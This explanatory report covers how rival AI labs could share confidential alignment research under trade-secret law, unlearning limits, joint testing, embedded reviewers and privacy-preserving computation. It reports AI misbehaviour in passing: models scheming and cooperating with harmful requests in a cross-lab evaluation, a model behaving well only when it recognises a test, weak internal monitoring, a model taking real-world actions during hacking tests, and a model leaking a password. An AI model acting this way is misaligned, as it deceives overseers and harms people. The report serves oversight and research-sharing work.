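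When the work ends, the recipient usually has to return or destroy the documents and any copies, though many agreements let its lawyers keep one copy in case of a dispute. The duty of confidence may continue for a fixed number of years or for as long as the information stays secret. A fixed term is risky for the owner because some US courts have found that trade secret protection ended when the term did.

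Confidentiality agreements differ most in how they treat information that people remember. A residuals clause lets the recipient's staff use ideas they remember unaided, provided they did not memorise them on purpose. Recipients like the clause because it spares them from proving that an engineer's later idea did not come from a document she read two years before. Owners often resist it because the most valuable part of a secret may be short enough to remember. Lab C's result can be stated in one sentence, so a residuals clause would let the recipient use nearly all of it.

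Few such clauses were written with AI models in mind. Lab A might argue that whatever its assistant learned in training also counts as unaided memory, because the assistant no longer has access to the document. The argument is weak, since training on a document is a deliberate way of retaining it and most clauses refer to individuals or employees. If a court accepted it, a lab could get around the rest of the agreement by training on everything it received and then deleting the files. Lab C could prevent the dispute by stating that the clause covers only human memory.

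### A dispute between two labs

In the best-known trade secrets lawsuit between AI labs, xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI's engineers and encouraged them to bring confidential information. By 2026 the case had narrowed to what Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI, said in one presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said that OpenAI wanted to learn the reinforcement learning and later training techniques behind xAI's Grok 4 model. OpenAI has said that it never employed Li or acquired xAI's secrets.

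Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026, allowed xAI to amend its complaint, and dismissed the case for good on 15 June. She considered it routine to ask candidates about their past work and found no evidence that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal confidential information, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

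In Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, the trade secrets lawyer Sarah Tishler explains the part of the ruling with the widest effect. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company can misappropriate a secret by acquiring, disclosing or using it. The judge held that acquisition requires active conduct, so OpenAI would not have been liable merely for receiving what Li chose to present.

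xAI gave notice of appeal in July, and hours later OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, reported. No decision on either had come to light by early December. xAI's separate suit against Li, who denies wrongdoing, was still going on in June.

The ruling offers some reassurance to a researcher who hears too much from a counterpart at another lab, because hearing a secret is not by itself misappropriation, but it offers none to a lab that then uses the secret. Apple makes a stronger claim in its suit against OpenAI, also filed in July. It alleges that one former employee downloaded confidential Apple files while working for OpenAI, and that another asked job candidates to bring prototypes and parts to interviews. OpenAI and the two men deny the allegations.

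In October, AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) reported that the judge was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. By late November, Apple was saying the court had ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI's countersuit accuses Apple of obtaining OpenAI's hardware plans by rehiring an employee who had spent six months at OpenAI.

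These disputes are about hiring, but they may still discourage voluntary sharing. A lab that might sue a rival, or be sued by one, has reason to keep a clear record of what it learned and from whom, and informal conversations between researchers make that record much harder to keep.

### When the recipient trains its assistant on the material

Suppose Lab C lends Lab A its full experiment record for safety research, and Lab A trains its AI research assistant on it. A year later the agreement ends, and Lab C asks Lab A to destroy its copies. Lab A can delete the files in an afternoon, but that doesn't remove what the assistant learned from them, such as to predict that a particular method will fail.

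Recent legal writing covers related questions better than this one. The patent law blog Written Description (2025) argues that secrecy suits model weights, training data and fine-tuning information better than patents do, mainly because this material is easy to keep secret. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* concludes that frontier weights and the methods behind them comfortably qualify as trade secrets, but that the status of a model's outputs is less clear. Both discuss a lab's own secrets, whereas Lab A's weights would contain another party's secrets.

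Advice to companies that put secrets into outside AI tools is more relevant here. Vinti and Choy (2026), in *AI Everywhere, Secrets at Risk*, warn that a company may lose protection if a provider trains on what its staff upload. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026) recommends terms that forbid training on the customer's data, limit human review, and provide rights to deletion and audit, but cautions that such terms cannot eliminate the risk. A cautious lawyer at Lab C would probably ask Lab A for the same terms. Lab A's assistant could then read the record during a task, but Lab A could not train it on the record.

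If the agreement doesn't cover model training, training a model on a trade secret for a forbidden purpose would probably still count as use, because US courts define use to include most ways of exploiting a secret. Selling the trained model could also disclose the secret, since researchers have repeatedly got language models to reproduce passages from their training data.

#### Whether a model can forget

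Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The reliable way is to return to a copy saved before the model saw the data and retrain from there without it. This is cheap if Lab A fine-tuned its assistant on the data last week, but very expensive if the data went into the first stage of training and months of other work followed.

Methods that adjust the finished weights take less compute, but they often hide knowledge without removing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger applied such methods, retrained each model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost, and tested it on others that could not be guessed from those. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. The results also suggest that facts learned in a later fine-tuning stage are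 easier to remove than facts learned in the first stage of training, which would help Lab A if it added the record during fine-tuning.

Even routine engineering can restore knowledge that a model has unlearned. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined models after quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run. Models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve general ability kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision, but 83% after quantization to four bits. A lab might therefore certify that its assistant had forgotten the record, then restore most of it by compressing the model.

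A more robust method trains a new model on the outputs of one that has undergone unlearning, so that the new model copies the behaviour without the hidden knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues found that a partial version was as robust as retraining from scratch on filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computing. For a frontier model, that is far too much computing to remove one experiment record. These results date from 2024 and 2025 and involve fairly small models, so better methods may exist now.

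The studies also tested whether models could still answer questions, while Lab C would care about something less direct, which is whether Lab A's assistant still has a lower opinion of the method. Suppose an untrained copy gives the method a 60% chance of working, the trained assistant gives it 10%, and after unlearning it gives 40%. In log-odds, unlearning has reversed

ln(6) ÷ ln(13.5) ≈ 0.69

of the change, because the odds have risen sixfold out of a possible 13.5. The assistant would answer no questions about Lab C's experiment and still keep nearly a third of what it had learned from it.

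This test requires a copy of the assistant that was not trained on the record. A lab that has such a copy can usually revert to it instead of attempting unlearning, so the best precaution is to save the model before training it on borrowed data. Because Lab A's weights are also secret, Lab C would need an auditor both labs trusted to run the test.

Regulators have ordered companies to delete models as well as the data used to build them. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face recognition models built from users' pictures. A lab would not want to risk a similar order against the assistant that writes most of its code.

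#### Whether one assistant can keep a safety-only promise

The agreement may limit Lab A to using the record for safety research, and the bill before Congress would require internal controls for the same purpose. How well Lab A can comply depends on where it stores the record.

| Where Lab A puts the record | How it removes the record later | How it keeps the record out of product work |
|---|---|---|
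| A folder the assistant can search | Deletes the folder, along with saved conversations that quote it | Gives access only to agents on safety projects |
| An adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to an unchanged model | Deletes the adapter | Attaches it only for safety projects |
| A separate safety assistant | Deletes the assistant | Never assigns it product work |
| The weights of its general assistant | Returns to an earlier copy or attempts unlearning | Has no reliable method |

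Telling the general assistant to ignore the record during product work would probably fail. Slocum and colleagues found that a warning about false training material barely weakened the beliefs the material had instilled. An assistant planning a product experiment might obey the instruction by never mentioning Lab C and still rank the method last.

The other three arrangements can also leak through the assistant's work. A safety assistant might write a plan that a product team later reads, or Lab A might train its next model on the assistant's transcripts. Removing every mention of Lab C from the transcripts may not be enough. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, even after the researchers had filtered them. The effect appeared when both models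 started from the same or closely matched weights, which is often true of successive models at one lab. It is unknown whether an opinion about a training method would spread the same way.

The boundary between safety and product work is also vague. If the record helps Lab A build a more honest model, Lab A will sell that model. Lab C could hardly object, since it shared the record to make models more honest. The agreement would work better if it named the uses Lab C wanted to prevent, such as improving coding speed or planning a launch, and required Lab A to log which projects had access to the record.

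Retrieval is therefore the sensible default for material from a rival. A model gives up beliefs based on retrieved documents more easily when challenged than beliefs from training, but Lab A can turn off the model's access to the folder containing those documents.

### Other duties of secrecy

A lab can give permission to share its own secrets but not other people's. If a jailbreak comes from a business customer's private conversations, as it may, the customer's contract and privacy law both limit what the lab can pass on. Cloud providers, data suppliers and outside evaluators have their own confidentiality terms, so a lab might need several parties' consent to share one experiment.

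US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even if both people are in California. Information its owner has published is generally exempt, so sharing a finding privately can carry a legal risk that posting it publicly would not. Most alignment findings are probably not controlled technology, but the Forum's Chris Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on both export rules and antitrust.

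Securities law matters when shared information could move a share price. If Lab B's partner or parent is a listed company, a rival's employee who learned of an important unreleased model and traded on that information could commit insider trading. Labs can handle this risk by restricting trading for people who receive such information.

Some details are too dangerous to share widely under any contract. US law restricts information about designing nuclear weapons even if a private company produced it. For biological and cyber threats, labs rely more on judgement. They can often send a rival the structure of an attack on a model without including the harmful answer the model gave.

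Employees have a limited exception to these duties. US law protects someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This exception would not protect a researcher at Lab C who thought it irresponsible to stay silent about a failed experiment and told Lab A.

### The five sample items

Lab A's jailbreak is a weak trade secret because anyone can look for it by experimenting with publicly sold models, and Lab A gains little from being the only one to know it. The main risk is a leak, so Lab A should share how the jailbreak disguises a request to fool the model, but leave out the chemistry. Rivals can train their safeguards on the disguise, and nobody would have much reason to ask for its return.

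Lab B's test result is probably a trade secret until the model is released, because it reveals what the lab is about to sell. Lab B may also need consent from the company whose network it copied for the test before describing that network. Lab B could share the success rate and a general description under a short agreement that forbids using the information for training or trading.

The failed experiment is a trade secret if courts protect negative know-how and Lab C has kept its notes secret. Lab C is free to share it, and a confidentiality agreement would let it do so without losing protection against other developers. But no agreement can make Lab A forget the main result, so Lab C should assume that Lab A will have it permanently. Lab C might accept that for a method it has dropped, especially if Lab A shared its own failed experiments in return.

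Lab B's training recipe is the clearest trade secret of the five items, and it may contain data and software that Lab B licenses but does not own. Lab B would also least want a rival to train its models on this item. A narrow licence could let named researchers at Lab A run the recipe on Lab B's computers to reproduce a safety result, without allowing Lab A to train an assistant on it.

The memo ranking research agendas is confidential, but much of it is the research lead's own judgement. If she left for Lab A, she could not take the memo, though she could still believe that debate does not work and plan her research accordingly. Lab A's assistant would not be free to use that judgement if it came from a borrowed copy of the memo. The law is thus more permissive when a researcher brings such a view to a new lab than when the lab gets it from a document.

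## Learning from a rival without receiving its documents

If Lab C keeps its memo in-house, Lab A can't train a model on it or lose track of a copy. Lab A may still learn something by testing Lab C's models, or from someone who has read Lab C's records and is allowed to report only conclusions. These arrangements avoid many of the problems of lending documents under contract, but a conclusion without its evidence may do little to change what Lab A's researchers already believe.

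### Testing each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results that August. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) compares Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both labs relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the model because they would have interfered with the tests.

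| What OpenAI tested | Main result |
|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy: whether a model puts its developer's rules above a user's requests | Claude handled conflicts best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Jailbreaks | Claude resisted less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Hallucination: whether a model makes up facts | Claude refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but made up more |
| Scheming: whether a model deceives people in pursuit of a goal | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning switched on |

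The exercise simulated scenarios involving misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that, in Anthropic's half, o3 behaved better than Anthropic's own Opus 4 on most measures. No model appeared seriously misaligned, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with harmful requests more readily than comparable Claude models did, and their answers included detailed instructions for making drugs and biological weapons.

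OpenAI warned against reading the scores as a ranking. For one test, its red-teamers developed the attacks on particular models, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations word for word to the others, so Claude could have had weaknesses that the attacks did not expose.

The exercise showed how the models behaved, but not how either lab had trained them or what it had tried and dropped. OpenAI learned a little about what Anthropic considers worth testing, since Anthropic's scenarios included spirituality, bizarre behaviour and whistleblowing, which OpenAI had not prioritised. But OpenAI concluded that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, so the exercise probably changed its views about what to research very little.

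Soon after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Joint testing is prone to such disputes because the tester collects many of a rival's outputs, which is also the first step in distillation. The two labs do not appear to have published a second round. Researchers can make similar comparisons without an agreement between labs, as members of Anthropic's fellows programme and Thinking Machines Lab did with their 300,000 queries about conflicting values.

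Joint testing suits Lab A's jailbreak, which Lab A can try on a rival's model. It could also produce a result like Lab B's seven break-ins out of ten, but only if Lab B gave a competitor access to its unreleased model. A rival's unfamiliar tests might reveal that Lab C's largest model behaves well only when it recognises a test, but not which training method caused this. They would also reveal nothing about Lab B's recipe or Lab C's ranking of agendas.

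### Reviewers who see inside

An outside reviewer can read records that a rival is not allowed to see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based on the internal version of a report that Anthropic had published in August. The METR researchers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples found only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

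A rival that reads the review has reason to trust Anthropic's monitoring less. But the rival can't tell from the review what the monitors missed, so it can't check whether its own monitors have the same gap.

Rivals can learn more from a number. Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives the reviewers' view that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Other labs could learn of this view without seeing any of Anthropic's experiments.

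Reviewers now get much closer to a developer's work. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. By then, METR's staff had spent much of an eleven-week assessment at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But METR could not describe some of what it saw, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of research bottlenecks, which would be the most useful information to a rival's assistant.

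On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies scheming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

Auditors will soon be more common. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, following a pledge they made in a voluntary accord with the White House. Auditors usually check whether a company does what it claims, so an audit may confirm that Lab C keeps good experiment logs without revealing their contents.

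Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and publish the outcome. Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already suits this approach because it divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

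In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this is premature. The study of how AI might escape human control has no settled methods, so evaluators have no accepted standard for checking a claim, and outsiders who see only verdicts cannot help develop one. Her argument applies more strongly to research priors, since an assistant told only that Lab C had good reasons to rank debate sixth could not examine those reasons.

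### What a reviewer may tell a rival

For its pilot study of AI agents inside four labs, METR saw private material from all of them. It wrote a private report for each company, asked each which private facts could be disclosed, and then wrote one public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but any of them could have silently left the study before agreeing to disclose anything. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, partly because it depends on good relations with them. As a result, no lab could use the public report to compare its own methods with a named rival's.

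METR also restricts access to confidential information among its own staff. Only researchers evaluating a private model may see its outputs, and they refer to it by an animal codename even in conversation (METR, 2026). Staff may not use private information when commenting on a lab. METR also warns them not to confirm that they lack access to something, because a rival could learn from what they rule out.

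These rules protect the labs, but they also make it harder to notice when one lab has already tried what another is planning. A reviewer at Lab A might read a plan to penalise deceptive answers while a colleague at Lab C reads the record of that method failing. If neither may tell the other, Lab A loses three months on a method already known to fail. The labs could authorise one senior reviewer to look for such overlaps and ask Lab C to release a summary of its result, without naming the lab that needs it. Lab C might still guess, since few labs could run the experiment.

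Reviewers can pass on general lessons through the tests they design. An evaluator that has seen a model recognise one deception test can write one that is harder to recognise and use it at every lab. METR eventually publishes many of its methods and tasks, which are less restricted than its clients' secrets. Other labs can then better detect the problem behind Lab C's failure without learning how Lab C found it.

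A body that holds several labs' secrets is also an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents in a security update. In March, attackers stole a key to public models. In May, they probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both as near misses.

Government evaluators face stricter rules in some respects. US law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn at work unless another law authorises it, so an American evaluator could not simply tell OpenAI what it had read at Anthropic. But governments can publish findings about how models behave. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions affecting real people and organisations during hacking tests with internet access. Anthropic's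 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs out of 43. Any rival could use that report to check its own test set-up.

Using a go-between does not remove the antitrust risk. The US Justice Department sued the software company RealPage in 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it private data and received recommended rents in return. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, any private data RealPage used to train its pricing models would have to be at least a year old. Rents are much more sensitive than safety tests, but the case shows that rivals can face antitrust claims without exchanging documents. An auditor should not tell Lab A that a rival's model will be ready in October, even without naming the rival.

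Of the five sample items, reviewers are most useful for Lab B's test result, which they can confirm and report without revealing the lab's training details. They could also pass on Lab A's jailbreak and, with permission, a summary of Lab C's failed experiment. They would disclose Lab C's plans if they repeated its ranking, and Lab B's product if they described its recipe.

### How airlines and nuclear operators do it

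Airlines compete for passengers but pool records of what nearly went wrong. Since 2007, a US programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing has combined data from airlines' flight recorders with reports that crews file voluntarily. MITRE, a non-profit, analyses the data. An airline can compare its own record with the industry's combined figures but cannot identify other airlines in them.

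The programme depends on confidentiality. Its members agree to use the data only for safety. Federal rules generally stop the aviation regulator from using an airline's voluntary flight data to punish it, except for criminal or deliberate acts, and regulations also protect approved voluntary submissions from public disclosure. At closed meetings twice a year, airline staff share accounts of their own incidents with one another, including some of the detail missing from the combined figures.

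The combined figures are informative because flights resemble one another. If pilots from six airlines get the same terrain warning on the same approach, an analyst can recognise the pattern from altitude, speed and position. Labs' alignment experiments are fewer and less alike, so an assistant would learn less from their combined figures.

Nuclear operators rely more on people to share lessons. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to inspect their plants. The teams include staff on loan from other utilities, who take what they learn back to their own plants. The institute gives each plant a confidential rating, and chief executives hear how their plants compare with the rest of the industry. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court allowed the nuclear regulator to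 withhold reports that the institute had given it voluntarily, because the institute did not normally release them to the public.

An AI equivalent would place Lab A's alignment researchers inside Lab C for two weeks. They could return with an informed view of why debate ranks sixth, which they could not get from a table of results. The nuclear industry could accept such visits because most utilities then had regional monopolies and lost little by showing an engineer from another state how they ran a reactor. AI labs sell to the same customers, so they would be showing their methods to their closest competitors.

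### Clean teams

Companies planning a merger have a similar problem. They need to know what they could save by combining, but until the deal closes they must keep competing, and the deal may fall through. They often appoint a group, called a clean team, of outside consultants, lawyers or staff who have no part in setting prices or planning products. The team reads both companies' confidential files and writes a report, which antitrust lawyers check before any manager sees it. Staff who join such a team may have to stay out of competing roles for some time if the merger fails.

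Joint ventures use the same arrangement when the partners compete outside the venture. US courts have looked favourably on such precautions. In *Omnicare v. UnitedHealth* (2011), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that two health insurers had conspired before their merger, partly because the insurers had shared pricing information as averages and through lawyers.

Suppose that Lab B has also tried penalising deceptive answers, and that it and Lab C appoint a clean team to compare their records. Each lab has scored the method on its own test. The team also looks for checks made outside the test and applies one definition of success to both labs' runs. Its report might contain only these invented figures:

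| Model size | Runs that reduced deception on the lab's test | Runs that also reduced it outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 16 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Largest | 6 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

A program that added up the labs' own scores would have reported six successes in seven for the largest models. The clean team was useful because it noticed that the labs had measured the wrong thing, which required someone to read the logs. The team's table would give an assistant most of what it needs to revise its view of the method.

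With only two labs, each can still work out the other's totals, so the team mainly protects the documents, the code and the reasons for each run. The team could not summarise Lab B's recipe in the same way, because a recipe is useful only in detail. The team could summarise the evidence behind a ranking of agendas, but each lab could work out the other's ranking from an average.

People on a clean team also remember what they read. To avoid this, the labs could give both archives to a fresh copy of an AI model, have it write the table, and then delete the copy and its working notes. They would have to agree on whose model to use and whose computers to run it on, and neither would want the other to control both.

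### Computing on records that stay private

Confidential computing addresses the question of whose computers to use, because some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that the machine's owner cannot read. The labs would agree on the program, in this case the model and its instructions, and the processor would produce a signed fingerprint of the program it had loaded. Each lab would check the fingerprint against the agreed program, then send its encrypted records with a key that only that program could use. The program would release only the agreed table.

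OpenMined, a non-profit, has piloted this approach for AI evaluation with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The pilot used a public model and public test questions as stand-ins for secret ones. The method suits Lab B's test result, because an evaluator could run hidden hacking tasks on a hidden model and both sides would learn only the score. In the 2025 exercise, by contrast, OpenAI had to send its test prompts to a rival's service.

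In October 2025 researchers broke this kind of seal with an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing under $1,000 and attached to a server's memory extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so neither rival lab should host it. A sealed program can also leak a secret if the model puts it in the output table.

Secure multi-party computation needs no special hardware. It lets several parties calculate a result together while each keeps its own figures hidden. Suppose Labs A, B and C have run 7, 2 and 9 failed experiments on a method and want to know only the total. Each splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, counting only the last two digits, and distributes the pieces:

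| Number to hide | Piece for Lab A | Piece for Lab B | Piece for Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's 7 | 41 | 88 | 78 |
| Lab B's 2 | 15 | 60 | 27 |
| Lab C's 9 | 73 | 5 | 31 |
| Column total, last two digits | 29 | 53 | 36 |

Each lab announces the total of its column. The three totals add up to 118, and the last two digits, 18, are the answer. No one can learn anything about a lab's number from a single piece of it. Researchers at Boston University used this kind of calculation in 2016 to measure the pay gap between men and women at 69 local employers, none of which had to show anyone its payroll.

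The calculation cannot reveal that a lab reported a false number or that Lab C's test measured the wrong thing. If two labs collude, they can work out the third's number. Running a large model over whole archives this way would be far too slow, so the method is best for counts that the labs have already defined in the same way.

Federated training comes closer to sharing a research prior. Each lab would receive a copy of the same model, use its own records to train that copy, and return only the changes to the weights. A coordinator would average the changes, apply the average to the model, and send it out for another round. The labs' own assistants have different architectures, so they could not be averaged this way, but the labs could train a common open-weight model to predict the results of alignment experiments.

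*MELLODDY* (Heyndrickx et al., 2023) describes how ten drug companies trained a shared model on confidential tests of more than 21 million molecules. Each company kept the final part of the model private so that the others could not see what it was testing for, and each got better predictions overall. Such test records naturally include molecules that did nothing, so the companies learned from one another's failures without seeing the records.

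They also had 2.6 billion measurements, whereas labs may have only a few large experiments on any one method. The difference matters because weight changes can reveal the data behind them, and the standard protection, differential privacy, adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the result. A setting called ε limits that influence, so replacing one record with any other can make a given result at most e^ε times more or less likely.

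The same limit applies to what anyone can learn from that record. If Lab C's experiment is the only private evidence about a method, the shared model can shift an assistant's odds by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 1, a fairly strong level of protection, an assistant that starts at 60% could fall no lower than about 36%. Falling to 10% would mean dividing the odds by 13.5, which requires ε of at least ln(13.5) ≈ 2.6. Differential privacy works well when many labs have each seen a little of the same pattern, but when one lab has run the only decisive experiment, the better the experiment is hidden, the less others can learn from it.

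### Questioning a rival's assistant

Lab A could also question Lab C's research assistant, which would search Lab C's records and estimate, for instance, the chance that penalising deceptive answers works in a large model. A filter would then determine what Lab A receives. No lab appears to have tried this in public. The nearest precedents are the 2025 exercise, which used public models without research records, and METR's pilot, in which labs let an outsider test their internal models and read the models' reasoning.

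*NDAI Agreements* (2025), by Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, provides some of the theory. It considers an inventor who wants to sell an idea but fears a buyer will take it after hearing it. Both send AI agents into a sealed computing environment, where the buyer's agent can inspect the idea. If there is no agreement on a price, the environment deletes what the buyer's agent learned. Lab A, however, would be paying for an answer it intends to keep.

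The assistant should not decide for itself what to withhold. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 identified one request as an attempt to trick it into revealing a password and reasoned that it should return nothing, but revealed the password in its explanation. Newer models may make this mistake less often, but a rival's assistant could try thousands of variations. A simple program that rejects any answer that does not fit a fixed format is safer.

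Suppose the filter allows only a probability rounded to the nearest ten per cent. There are eleven possible answers, so each carries at most log₂(11) ≈ 3.5 bits. Two hundred answers carry at most about 690 bits, roughly as much as 86 characters of plain text, which is too little for Lab A to copy a training recipe.

A rival could still learn a great deal about a short secret. Lab C's eight agendas can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and identifying one order takes about 15.3 bits, so five well-chosen answers could in principle reveal it. A limit on the amount of information therefore protects long documents much better than it protects opinions. The filter would also have to restrict what the questions can be about, and a refusal can be revealing if the assistant refuses only when Lab C has something to hide.

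Lab A's questions also reveal information, since asking about a method tells Lab C that Lab A is considering it. An independent host could keep the questions in a sealed environment and give Lab C only a count of them, but Lab C would then have to trust the host to reject questions about launch dates. Lab A would need some assurance that the answers were honest, which it could get by including questions about experiments it had already run.

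This arrangement would suit Lab C's failed experiment best. An answer of 10% would warn Lab A's assistant, and a short list of follow-up questions could reveal the model's size, the number of runs and whether Lab C had checked behaviour outside the test. Lab C could begin by giving its assistant only records of abandoned projects, so that a leak through the filter would not expose the ranking or any method Lab C still uses.
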